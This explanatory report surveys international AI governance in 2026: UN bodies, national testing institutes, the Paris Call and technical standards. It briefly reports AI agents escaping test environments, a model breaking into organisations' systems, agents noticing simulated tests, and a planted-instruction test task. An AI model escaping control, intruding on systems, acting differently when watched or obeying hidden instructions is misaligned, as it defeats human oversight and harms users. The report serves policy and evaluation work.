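# International bodies for AI standards and verification: what would be needed beyond the United Nations' existing mechanisms

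## What the United Nations does on AI and what it lacks

In September 2026 twenty-two political leaders asked the member states of the United Nations (UN) to explore creating an international institution for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The institution would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when those systems pass agreed levels of ability. No UN body does this today. The UN has a scientific panel of forty experts, which published its first report in July 2026, and a yearly dialogue between governments, which was first held a few days later. Some UN agencies also work on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) writes technical standards, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, has a recommendation on AI ethics. The tasks of a new institution would depend on how much of the work these bodies already do.

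### The call of September 2026

The request is the last of three demands in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short statement published by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. He and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it in New York on 21 September, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from several companies' test environments. The signatories write that companies should test models before deployment and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The most tentative demand is for UN members "to build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" with the three tasks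 above.

Governments can spend years exploring the proposal. The statement is not binding and sets up no agency, and governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any testing regime, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Støre was more concrete in the Norwegian press and compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

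Twenty countries backed the text at launch, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The European signatories came from Finland, Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova, and the others came from Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. Most of these countries have no frontier developer. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore signed because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation, The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

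The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Russia did not sign either, so the Call has no signature from any permanent member of the UN Security Council. The American and Chinese absences matter most, since most frontier developers work in those two countries.

The statement is still open for endorsement, but the number of signatories has hardly grown. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day after the launch. That count may include one late signature, or it may count Finland twice, since its president and prime minister both signed. Two months later, Biometric Update still reported 22 leaders in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

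Not every country that stayed out was hostile. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency. The United States' position is harder to judge. Two days before the launch, President Donald Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), although American and Chinese officials were then discussing a channel for raising AI concerns with each other.

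Some people who want more control over AI dislike the plan for the opposite reason. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the aim but warned that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on, as cash.ch reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thinks the European Union and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and the statutes against hacking, and by threatening executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. Spielkamp has a point about speed, but his remedy only works for governments with some power over the developers, and countries such as Kenya or Iceland can do very little to a laboratory in California.

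### The terms

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones. Governments adopted roughly this definition in the Bletchley Declaration, at a 2023 summit in Britain, though the passage that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes from it also covers some narrow systems that could cause harm. A model at the frontier this winter will be ordinary in a year or two, but just as dangerous. A *capability threshold*, a defined level of ability at which extra duties or consultations begin, avoids this problem because it doesn't change when better models appear.

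The remaining terms are easiest to tell apart using an example. Suppose governments agree that before releasing any frontier model, a developer must test whether it could help someone with biological weapons.

That sentence is not yet a *standard*, which is an agreed, written specification of what a developer, a model or a regulator must do or achieve. A developer could comply with the sentence by asking the model three questions. A standard would have to specify the tasks, the testers' qualifications, how much time they get, and whether the model's safety filters are on during testing.

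*Evaluation* means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. For example, biologists might spend some weeks trying to get step-by-step help from the model, then compare that help with what they could have found through a search engine.

*Verification* means giving one party justified confidence that another is keeping an agreed rule, chiefly by detecting violations. If the rule requires testing before release, officials in one country would want to know that a laboratory in another ran the tests, ran them before the release, and ran them on the same model that the public now uses. They could not learn this by repeating the evaluation. An alarming test result would not prove a violation either. A developer whose model turns out to be very good at weapons biology may still have complied, because the rule requires a test but does not restrict the score.

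*Certification* is a formal finding by an authorised body that a firm, a product or a country meets a standard. In the example, the certificate could go to the model, to the laboratory's testing procedure, or to the national regulator that supervises the laboratory. *Enforcement* means making a violator stop or pay, through a fine, a ban on selling the model, or sanctions. A verifier can catch a laboratory skipping the tests but have no power to act, and a government can punish a laboratory on evidence that no outsider can check.

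### The Panel

Both UN mechanisms originate in the Global Digital Compact, part of the Pact for the Future that UN members adopted in 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and an independent review. They serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments, companies and the UN, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the Panel.

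The Panel assesses evidence and reports to governments every year, and it may publish shorter briefs in between. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, observed in July that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. The Panel has no inspectors, so it does not fill that gap. When the Panel took up the loss of human control in September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged outside experts, including people at the frontier laboratories, to engage with it (Emirati news agency WAM, 2026), but the laboratories are free to decline.

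The preliminary report appeared on 1 July. It covers seven domains, including the state of the science, economic effects, security, human rights, and the management and reliability of AI systems. The Panel's main warning, in the summary that the United Nations (2026) released, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel also warns that good AI policy depends on scientific findings, but that governments which wait for conclusive ones may miss their chance to prevent harm. In a statement alongside the report, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users. He also pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

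The Panel followed in September with a thematic brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, published alongside the Call. Since the Panel's July publication, agents being tested at OpenAI had escaped and reached the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. The Panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control, as quoted by Biometric Update. This statement is stronger than the July warning about safeguards, and it rests on a single well-documented event rather than on trends.

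Work of this kind is necessary for the biological-weapons rule but not sufficient. The Panel can tell governments how much models in general help with such weapons and how far to trust the existing tests, but not whether a particular laboratory tested a model it recently released.

### The Dialogue

The General Assembly established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with resolution 79/325. It is the first forum under an Assembly mandate where member states meet on AI governance together with companies, researchers and civil society. Every government has an equal seat, which is a large part of the forum's appeal to countries without an AI industry. According to the ITU, states with advanced AI sectors have shaped most of the existing rules, and the states most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first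 session. The ITU, UNESCO, the UN's technology office and the Secretary-General's own office jointly run the secretariat.

The mandate of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is limited to discussion and excludes military uses of AI. Governments use the Dialogue to exchange practices and experience and to try to build common approaches. Officials stressed before the first session that it should complement existing initiatives rather than centralise them, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

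The exclusion of military AI covers more than it seems to, because a hospital and a military can use the same general-purpose model. Delegates may discuss how to test a commercial model for help with biological weapons, but a model that a defence ministry trains for itself and never releases is presumably excluded, though it might be more worrying. The exclusion probably made the forum easier for the military powers to accept. A verifier working under the same limit would struggle from the start, since inspectors who may not ask about military models cannot say much about which models a country has.

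The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its programme, which the United Nations (2026) published in June, had four themes: opportunities and implications, bridging AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. It followed six months of consultations, with more than 1,500 written submissions. According to the ITU's summary of them, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. This matters for any proposed safety institution, because the governments that would have to vote for it have, on the whole, a different first priority. The Call seems to take this into account, as it asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

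Tammsaar had hoped that the Geneva meeting would be AI's "San Francisco moment", after the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945, but the outcome was more modest and obliges no state to act. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, Guterres named four priorities (safety, red lines, capacity and transparency), and participants emphasised science-based collaboration as the foundation for dealing with trust, equity and access. More than five hundred of the submissions had asked for the process to continue, and a second session will take place in New York in May 2027.

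### The calendar after September

Guterres welcomed the Call the day it launched and repeated its third demand almost word for word. Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards that would start with scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, took up the idea. By 23 November, Biometric Update reports, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed the network's declaration, which urges the General Assembly to open negotiations.

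On that same day the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), he described comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents, and the capacity to test AI in local conditions. He did not ask every country to adopt the same model. The summit kept the order of priorities from the Geneva consultations. Its closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments and investors to put more money into AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors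 that several countries could share.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to meet the deadline. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the choice of successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. On 15 December, the General Assembly holds an informal plenary on responsible AI to build political support for the New York session. An informal plenary is a discussion and passes no resolutions. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

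### Seven functions

An international system for frontier AI could perform seven functions. The table sets each of them against the biological-weapons rule.

| Function | What it would mean for the rule | Does the UN do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Establish how much help models can give, and how reliable the tests are | Yes, through the Panel |
| Convene states | Bring governments together to agree on the rule, and again when a model crosses a threshold | Partly: the Dialogue meets once a year, and no threshold triggers a meeting |
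| Set standards | Write down what counts as a sufficient test | Partly: the ITU writes technical standards, but not for this |
| Test models | Run the test, or train and equip people who can | No |
| Verify | Check that laboratories everywhere ran the test on the model they released | No |
| Share incident reports | Warn other countries when a safeguard fails | No |
| Enforce | Penalise a developer or a state that breaks the rule | No |

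The two "partly" entries need explaining. The Dialogue meets yearly, which suits a subject that changes more slowly than AI. If a laboratory crossed a dangerous threshold in June 2027, just after the New York session, the Dialogue would not meet again for most of a year. The Security Council can meet at short notice, and it discussed AI in September 2026. But no government has defined the thresholds that would trigger such a meeting, and no developer is required to tell the UN that it has crossed one.

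The ITU does more work on AI standards than its critics acknowledge. The study group that writes its security standards raised the number of its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year, and in July the ITU launched a group on trust and identity for agents with the backing of 54 governments. Many developing countries take part, and 29 of the 42 national delegations at the study group's June plenary came from client countries of the World Bank. The work covers matters such as how an agent proves its identity, what records it must leave, and how an operator can suspend it. A standard for testing AI on weapons biology would be a different kind of document, and even a perfect one would not settle who must comply, who inspects, and what penalty follows a failure, according to Biometric Update.

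Outside the UN, the British and American governments have institutes that test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the laboratories. Accascina asks why the other 191 states should go without that assurance. He proposes a small standing evaluation unit built from existing UN assets, such as its International Computing Centre, to which the laboratories would extend the agreements they already have with the two governments. The unit would be inexpensive and would need no treaty. The main difficulty, which Accascina concedes, is that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and neither shows much willingness to open its laboratories. Voluntary agreements also let the laboratory decide which model to hand over and when, so the unit could produce evaluations but could not verify anything.

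Incident reporting looks like the easiest missing function to add, if only because the signatories of the Call, Singapore and the Secretary-General have all asked for it in the space of three months. Accascina found no shared infrastructure for reporting incidents across borders.

Verification is the hardest part. Balakrishnan treated verification and standard-setting as separate jobs that need different kinds of institution, and cited the ITU as the precedent for standards and the IAEA for verification. He said the obstacle is that countries do not trust one another while they compete strategically over advanced technology. That distrust is the main reason verification is needed, but it also makes states reluctant to let a verifier in.

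The Call does not mention enforcement, either among the new institution's three tasks or among its demands on companies and governments. Enforcement currently belongs to national governments. In June 2026, after concern about a reported way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, the US government directed the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the evidence behind the decision raised questions at the time and left it unclear how anyone could review it. Within the UN, only the Security Council can order measures that bind every state, and each of its five permanent members has a veto. The United States or China could therefore block a penalty against one of its own laboratories.

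## The network of national AI testing institutes

Governments already pool some of their AI testing outside the UN. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links public testing institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It compares testing methods and runs joint exercises, but it has never been responsible for checking whether developers follow rules. Its members see a model before release only if the company chooses to show it to them.

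### From safety to measurement

Britain set up its institute in 2023, after hosting the first AI safety summit, and other governments followed. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, several of them said they would try to make their testing methods compatible and exchange information about models' capabilities and risks. The Network began that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

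China is not a member of the network. The United States, Britain, France and Japan are members, although none of the four signed the September 2026 Call.

The members dropped the word "safety" from the Network's name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain also became the Network's coordinator. In its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government attributed the change to the pace of AI development and emphasized public trust and adoption. Britain's AI Safety Institute had already become the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, as BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* noted. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and FedScoop noted the same trend when a consortium under the institute's parent agency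 changed its name.

The network's new name describes its work fairly well. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed after meeting in San Diego that evaluators should set their objective before testing, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat them, and report uncertainty. They did not agree on how flexible a report template should be or which findings to withhold.

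The Network's first best-practice document followed in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the document's advice to independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping test settings comparable, and capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A government that wanted to enforce the biological-weapons rule could borrow these methods, but it would still have to decide how much testing to require of developers and which results should delay a release.

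The Network has no power to demand a model from a developer, certify a model, penalise anyone or make a member follow its advice.

### Three joint exercises

The institutes ran their first joint exercise as a pilot for the network's launch in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download, on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it was given.

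The institutes published the second exercise, which covered conversation in different languages, in June 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Testing several languages makes sense for a network with members on five continents, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

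That third exercise, in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore's institute led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this strand in detail. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group were ordinary jobs that an agent could easily do unsafely, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contains a password.

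Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. The larger, closed-weight model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%. Even the weakest category in the conversational exercise had scored higher than the best language here, but the comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks. The pass rates also reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution.

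This exercise could not show whether two institutes would get the same score from the same test, because Singapore ran the main tests for everyone. The other institutes translated the tasks and judged the results in their own languages, and the differences between them came from how they judged. Annotators disagreed about cases such as whether it is harmful to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some forced every result into pass or fail, while others more readily marked results as impossible to assess.

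Automated grading introduced further errors. Two other models served as judges. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, usually because the judge was too lenient. For example, the judges classed one task as harmless even though it asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. The French institute noticed that the grading prompt required the judge to guess what kind of risk each task posed, although the testers already knew, and wrote a version without that step. Korea's institute tested models of different sizes and found that the larger ones were generally safer. The fraud tasks were an exception, and the institute could not tell whether the model or the judge caused it.

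The British institute led the other strand, on hacking. Three members (Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office) ran these tests themselves, on two open models. They gave the models ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level puzzles and 79 puzzles from a second, easier benchmark. They first did baseline runs to check that their set-ups matched, then varied the settings one at a time. The software for the harder benchmark came from the American institute, although the United States took no part.

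The choice of benchmark mattered far more than the wording of the prompt or the tools the agent had. On the easier benchmark, one model had mixed results across attempts on 57% of the puzzles, and the second model on 49%, so two testers who each try every puzzle once could easily report different results. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The fraud and leakage results came from a single run per model and language, so small differences there mean little.

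Neither model gained much from a budget above a million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), but this finding may be out of date. Both were open models from 2025, and agents that can work usefully for many hours might well benefit from a larger budget. A tester who kept the million-token limit would then underestimate them.

Testers can therefore make tests reproducible by recording every setting, agreeing beforehand on what counts as a pass, repeating each task at least five times, and checking machine graders against people. These steps are hardest to follow in the tests where they matter most, such as those on weapons biology. Outsiders need the tasks to repeat a test, but publishing good ones could help people who want to cause harm. According to AISI, Canada's institute recommends openness about methods but would withhold the sensitive data. Institutes could still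 share such tasks in confidence, which is one of the better arguments for a closed network.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded every member's role in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya progressed from annotating answers to designing tasks on phishing and impersonation, but no document records it running a model. This does not prove that Kenya couldn't run one, but it does mean that a country can take part in every exercise and still depend on others for computing power, access to models and scoring rules. The September 2026 Call asks for trusted evaluation in every region, which the Network has not yet achieved.

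### Access by permission

An institute needs the developer's consent to test a frontier model before release. In Britain and the United States, developers consent through voluntary agreements. They give the institute access to an unreleased model, and its staff measure the model's dangerous capabilities and try to break its safeguards. The developer can then fix the problems they find before release.

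The testing has been useful. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that by December 2025 the British testers needed several hours to find a universal way around a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for earlier models. They had also found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested. But the developer decides who gets access and in what form, and Adan and colleagues point out that seeing only a model's inputs and outputs is not enough for many rigorous audits.

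A developer can withhold a model from a national institute. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the British institute test it first, although it had given access to American bodies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this had not happened with an Anthropic model before. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States.

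Three weeks later, a day after the launch of the September 2026 Call, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the British until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim seems to conflict with de Zoete's letter, which says that his institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

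Accounts of the first refusal differ. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes it to a request from the White House. Some weeks before that request became known, ITPro had reported the refusal as Anthropic's decision. According to a Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

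The US government gave way within a month. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again share models with the British institute, according to Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day. Asked whether it would last, he told Bloomberg that a country dependent on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any such result is.

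According to the reports, a request was apparently enough. The British institute's arrangements with the companies did not protect it from the companies' own government. Washington's motive was not absurd, since a government may want to know what a model can do before foreign officials find out. But a tester in this position can work only as long as the companies' government allows it. Britain is about the best-placed country to get such a decision reversed, because it is a close ally and its institute is the best-funded government agency doing this kind of work. Kenya could not have counted on the same result, and the reported reversal covers only Britain.

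### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of whom joined by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that governments and developers signed.

Official lists of the Paris declaration's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and leaves out one company, Sakana AI.

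Those three governments did attend. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, listed the foreign leaders present from the French communiqué, and their countries and France are the nine on the Dutch list. The Dutch page may therefore have mistakenly listed attendees rather than signatories. The three could also have signed late, since the declaration stayed open for endorsement, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still lists six states on the evening after the Dutch page appeared, so six is the safer number. All of the six except France had already signed the September 2026 Call. The United States sent its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to the talks but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

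In the French text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and in the Dutch text, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian text omits the word "verification", and no version specifies who would verify what.

The declaration is more definite on evaluation. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. The framework would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories recognise the Network's role in making methods and results comparable and available to countries in different regions. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which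 could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results.

The repository would be new, and the Network's exercises suggest it is worth having, provided that the format records settings and the number of attempts. Someone will first have to settle the template question that the institutes left open in San Diego. The declaration adds little on access, though, because developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gave one institute access for a week and refused the others could probably claim to comply.

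Critics, including the French safety group CeSIA, said the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the content was fine but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up.

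As critics point out, nobody can make a signatory keep these promises. A public repository can still do some good, because journalists and customers will see whose results are missing. This pressure is weak, and it doesn't apply to Google or Meta, which made no such promises.

### What a pooled test can verify

The biological-weapons rule, which requires a test before every release, is a good case for checking whether a common framework with shared results is the beginning of a verification system.

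If five institutes test the same model and all get the same score, the measurement is much more trustworthy than a single institute's. But they tested only what the company gave them, so they still don't know whether it has a stronger model that it uses only internally. They also can't rule out that the company altered the model after the tests. They could retest the public version to look for changes, but a difference in scores might come from a harmless update, and the hacking exercise showed how much scores vary even without an update.

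A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In at least seven English-language cases in the fraud and leakage exercise, the agents seemed to realise that their surroundings were simulated. One agent invented personal details for a false identity application and added a reminder to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues recommend better-designed tools, which would remove some of the clues, but a tester would still struggle to prove that a capable model had not recognised the simulation.

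Other rules suit testing much better. If governments agreed that any model on public sale must refuse detailed help with biological weapons, every institute with an account could check this after release without asking permission, and a model that gave such help would be direct evidence of a violation. Pooling their work would help, because ten institutes can test more languages and more ways around a model's refusals than one can, and it would be harder for a developer to dismiss their finding as one government's bias. The institutes would still need some legal protection, because outside researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

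If a developer reports that its model offers no meaningful help with weapons and several institutes find that it does, the developer's own tests were probably inadequate. This finding is useful to a regulator, though it does not prove that anyone broke the rule.

Pooled testing can therefore verify some rules about how a released model behaves, but not rules about what a developer does, such as what it trains, what it runs internally and when it tests its models. Verifying those rules would require records, people on site, or checks on training and hardware.

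### A secretariat or a treaty

Britain coordinates the Network, so when Washington cut off early access to the newest models in September, even the coordinator lost it. A permanent secretariat would not have prevented that, but it could run the repository, maintain the report template, and keep a private stock of test tasks that developers have not seen. It could also buy computing time so that institutes such as Kenya's can run their own tests. Adan and colleagues argue that access has to come with control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity, and a small common budget is probably the easiest way to provide continuity.

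The objections to a secretariat are fairly modest. It would cost money and could slow down a group of specialists who work well informally. If three rich members paid for it, they would continue to set the priorities. The secretariat would also have no models of its own to test.

A treaty could go further by requiring each member to make its developers give the other members' institutes access to frontier models a fixed number of days before release. It could also forbid host governments from interfering. This would directly address what went wrong in September.

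The Network's value depends almost entirely on the United States. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements for developers, although Reuters thought in October that this position was shifting. The United States may still be a member partly because the Network is informal. A treaty among the other nine members would leave out the government with power over OpenAI and Anthropic. China would be outside too, and admitting it could make American companies unwilling to show the Network anything. Companies may hesitate in any case, since a firm that trusts one institute with an unreleased model might not trust ten. Even Japan, which has its own institute and supports more exchange on risk assessment, stressed at the Paris meeting that states may supervise models in different ways.

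The case for a secretariat is good even if access stays voluntary. A full treaty looks premature while the American government has not agreed to the principle. Governments could first try a smaller bargain, in which each host government promises in writing not to stop its developers from sharing models with other members' institutes. Companies would keep the right to refuse, and the American government could still test models first, as long as it did not make the others wait until after release.

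## Technical standards bodies and the EU AI Act

National institutes can agree on how to test a model, but most developers are free to ignore them. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards and codes, as European product law usually does. Many of the world's AI standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the ITU, but none of these bodies can force anyone to follow its standards.

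### How ISO, IEC and the ITU write standards

ISO and the IEC are private associations based in Geneva. Each country has one member in each organisation, usually its national standards body, which may be a private association or a government agency. The two organisations write AI standards together in a committee called SC 42, which they set up in 2017. The American standards body runs the committee's secretariat.

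The countries active in a committee vote on whether to start work on a proposed standard. Experts nominated by the national bodies then draft the text in a working group, often for more than a year. Every national body can vote on the draft in a twelve-week ballot. It passes if at least two-thirds of the active countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Comments can lead to another round. The process usually takes about three years, so a standard for testing frontier models proposed at the end of 2023 would be coming out about now, and its drafters would have started with chatbots in mind.

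Kenya's vote counts as much as America's in the ballot, but the working group settles most of the text beforehand, and what it decides depends on who attends. Employers generally pay for the experts' time and travel, which a large company can afford for years and a ministry in a poor country often can't. Developers therefore help to write the standards that auditors apply to them. This is normal in standardisation, because developers know the most about the subject.

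The ITU is a UN agency, so governments are its full members. Companies can join its standards work for about 32,000 Swiss francs a year, with lower rates for small firms and firms in poor countries. Drafting a purely technical text may take years, but once a study group thinks it is ready, approval can take as little as two months. Texts with consequences for policy or regulation go through a slower procedure in which only governments decide. One government's opposition at the final meeting can stop approval. A safety standard for frontier models would almost certainly fall under the slower procedure, so the United States or China could block it.

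Seventeen developing countries from Sub-Saharan Africa attended the June plenary of the ITU's security group, according to Biometric Update. The World Bank has nevertheless advised governments not to wait for standards to mature before acting.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation has to assess risks, consider how its AI could affect people and society, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and how staff can report concerns. The organisation chooses the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the rest.

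Private auditors, not ISO, issue certificates after reading documents, interviewing staff and sampling records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

The certificate shows that an auditor found a management system that met the standard, within the part of the organisation that the certificate names. It does not show whether a particular model is safe, because the standard sets no pass mark for models and no compulsory tests, and the auditor does not have to run the model. In the case of the biological-weapons rule, a laboratory could earn a certificate by having a procedure for assessing misuse, following it and recording the decision. If the procedure consisted of an easy test, the auditor might question whether it suited the risk, but could not point to a required score that the model had failed to reach.

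Anthropic announced its management system certificate in January 2025. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that its model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing. A company can have an orderly process and still make a serious mistake. But a management system does at least produce records, which an inspector would need to check whether a laboratory ran a test before release.

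### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Trade law gives some international standards legal weight. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base compulsory technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety. Under the agreement, a rule that follows the relevant standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

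Peru won a case against the EU under this provision in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, although an international food standard allowed other species to use the name with a qualifier such as "Peruvian". If ISO published a standard for testing frontier models, a country that required a different test could face the same kind of complaint.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade would not make any government regulate AI, because it applies only once a government has decided to have a rule. It also covers goods, and WTO members have not settled whether a model that people use over the internet is a good or a service, though it looks more like a service. A weak international standard could do some harm, since exporting countries could use it to challenge stricter rules elsewhere. The stricter country would have a decent defence, because in EC–Sardines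 the WTO's Appellate Body required the complaining country to prove that the international standard was good enough for the rule's purpose.

The EU links standards to law more directly. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a *harmonised standard* for a particular law, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, a firm that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Most firms follow the standard, though they may use another method if they show that it is as good.

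ISO/IEC 42001 does not give firms a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and the European committee drafted a separate standard for quality management. The Commission asked in 2023 for standards on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, but the drafters missed the deadline. That delay was a main reason for postponing the duties on high-risk uses. The EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to move many of these duties to December 2027, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The postponement does not affect the rules for general-purpose models, for which a code of practice serves in place of a harmonised standard.

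### The EU's rules for frontier models

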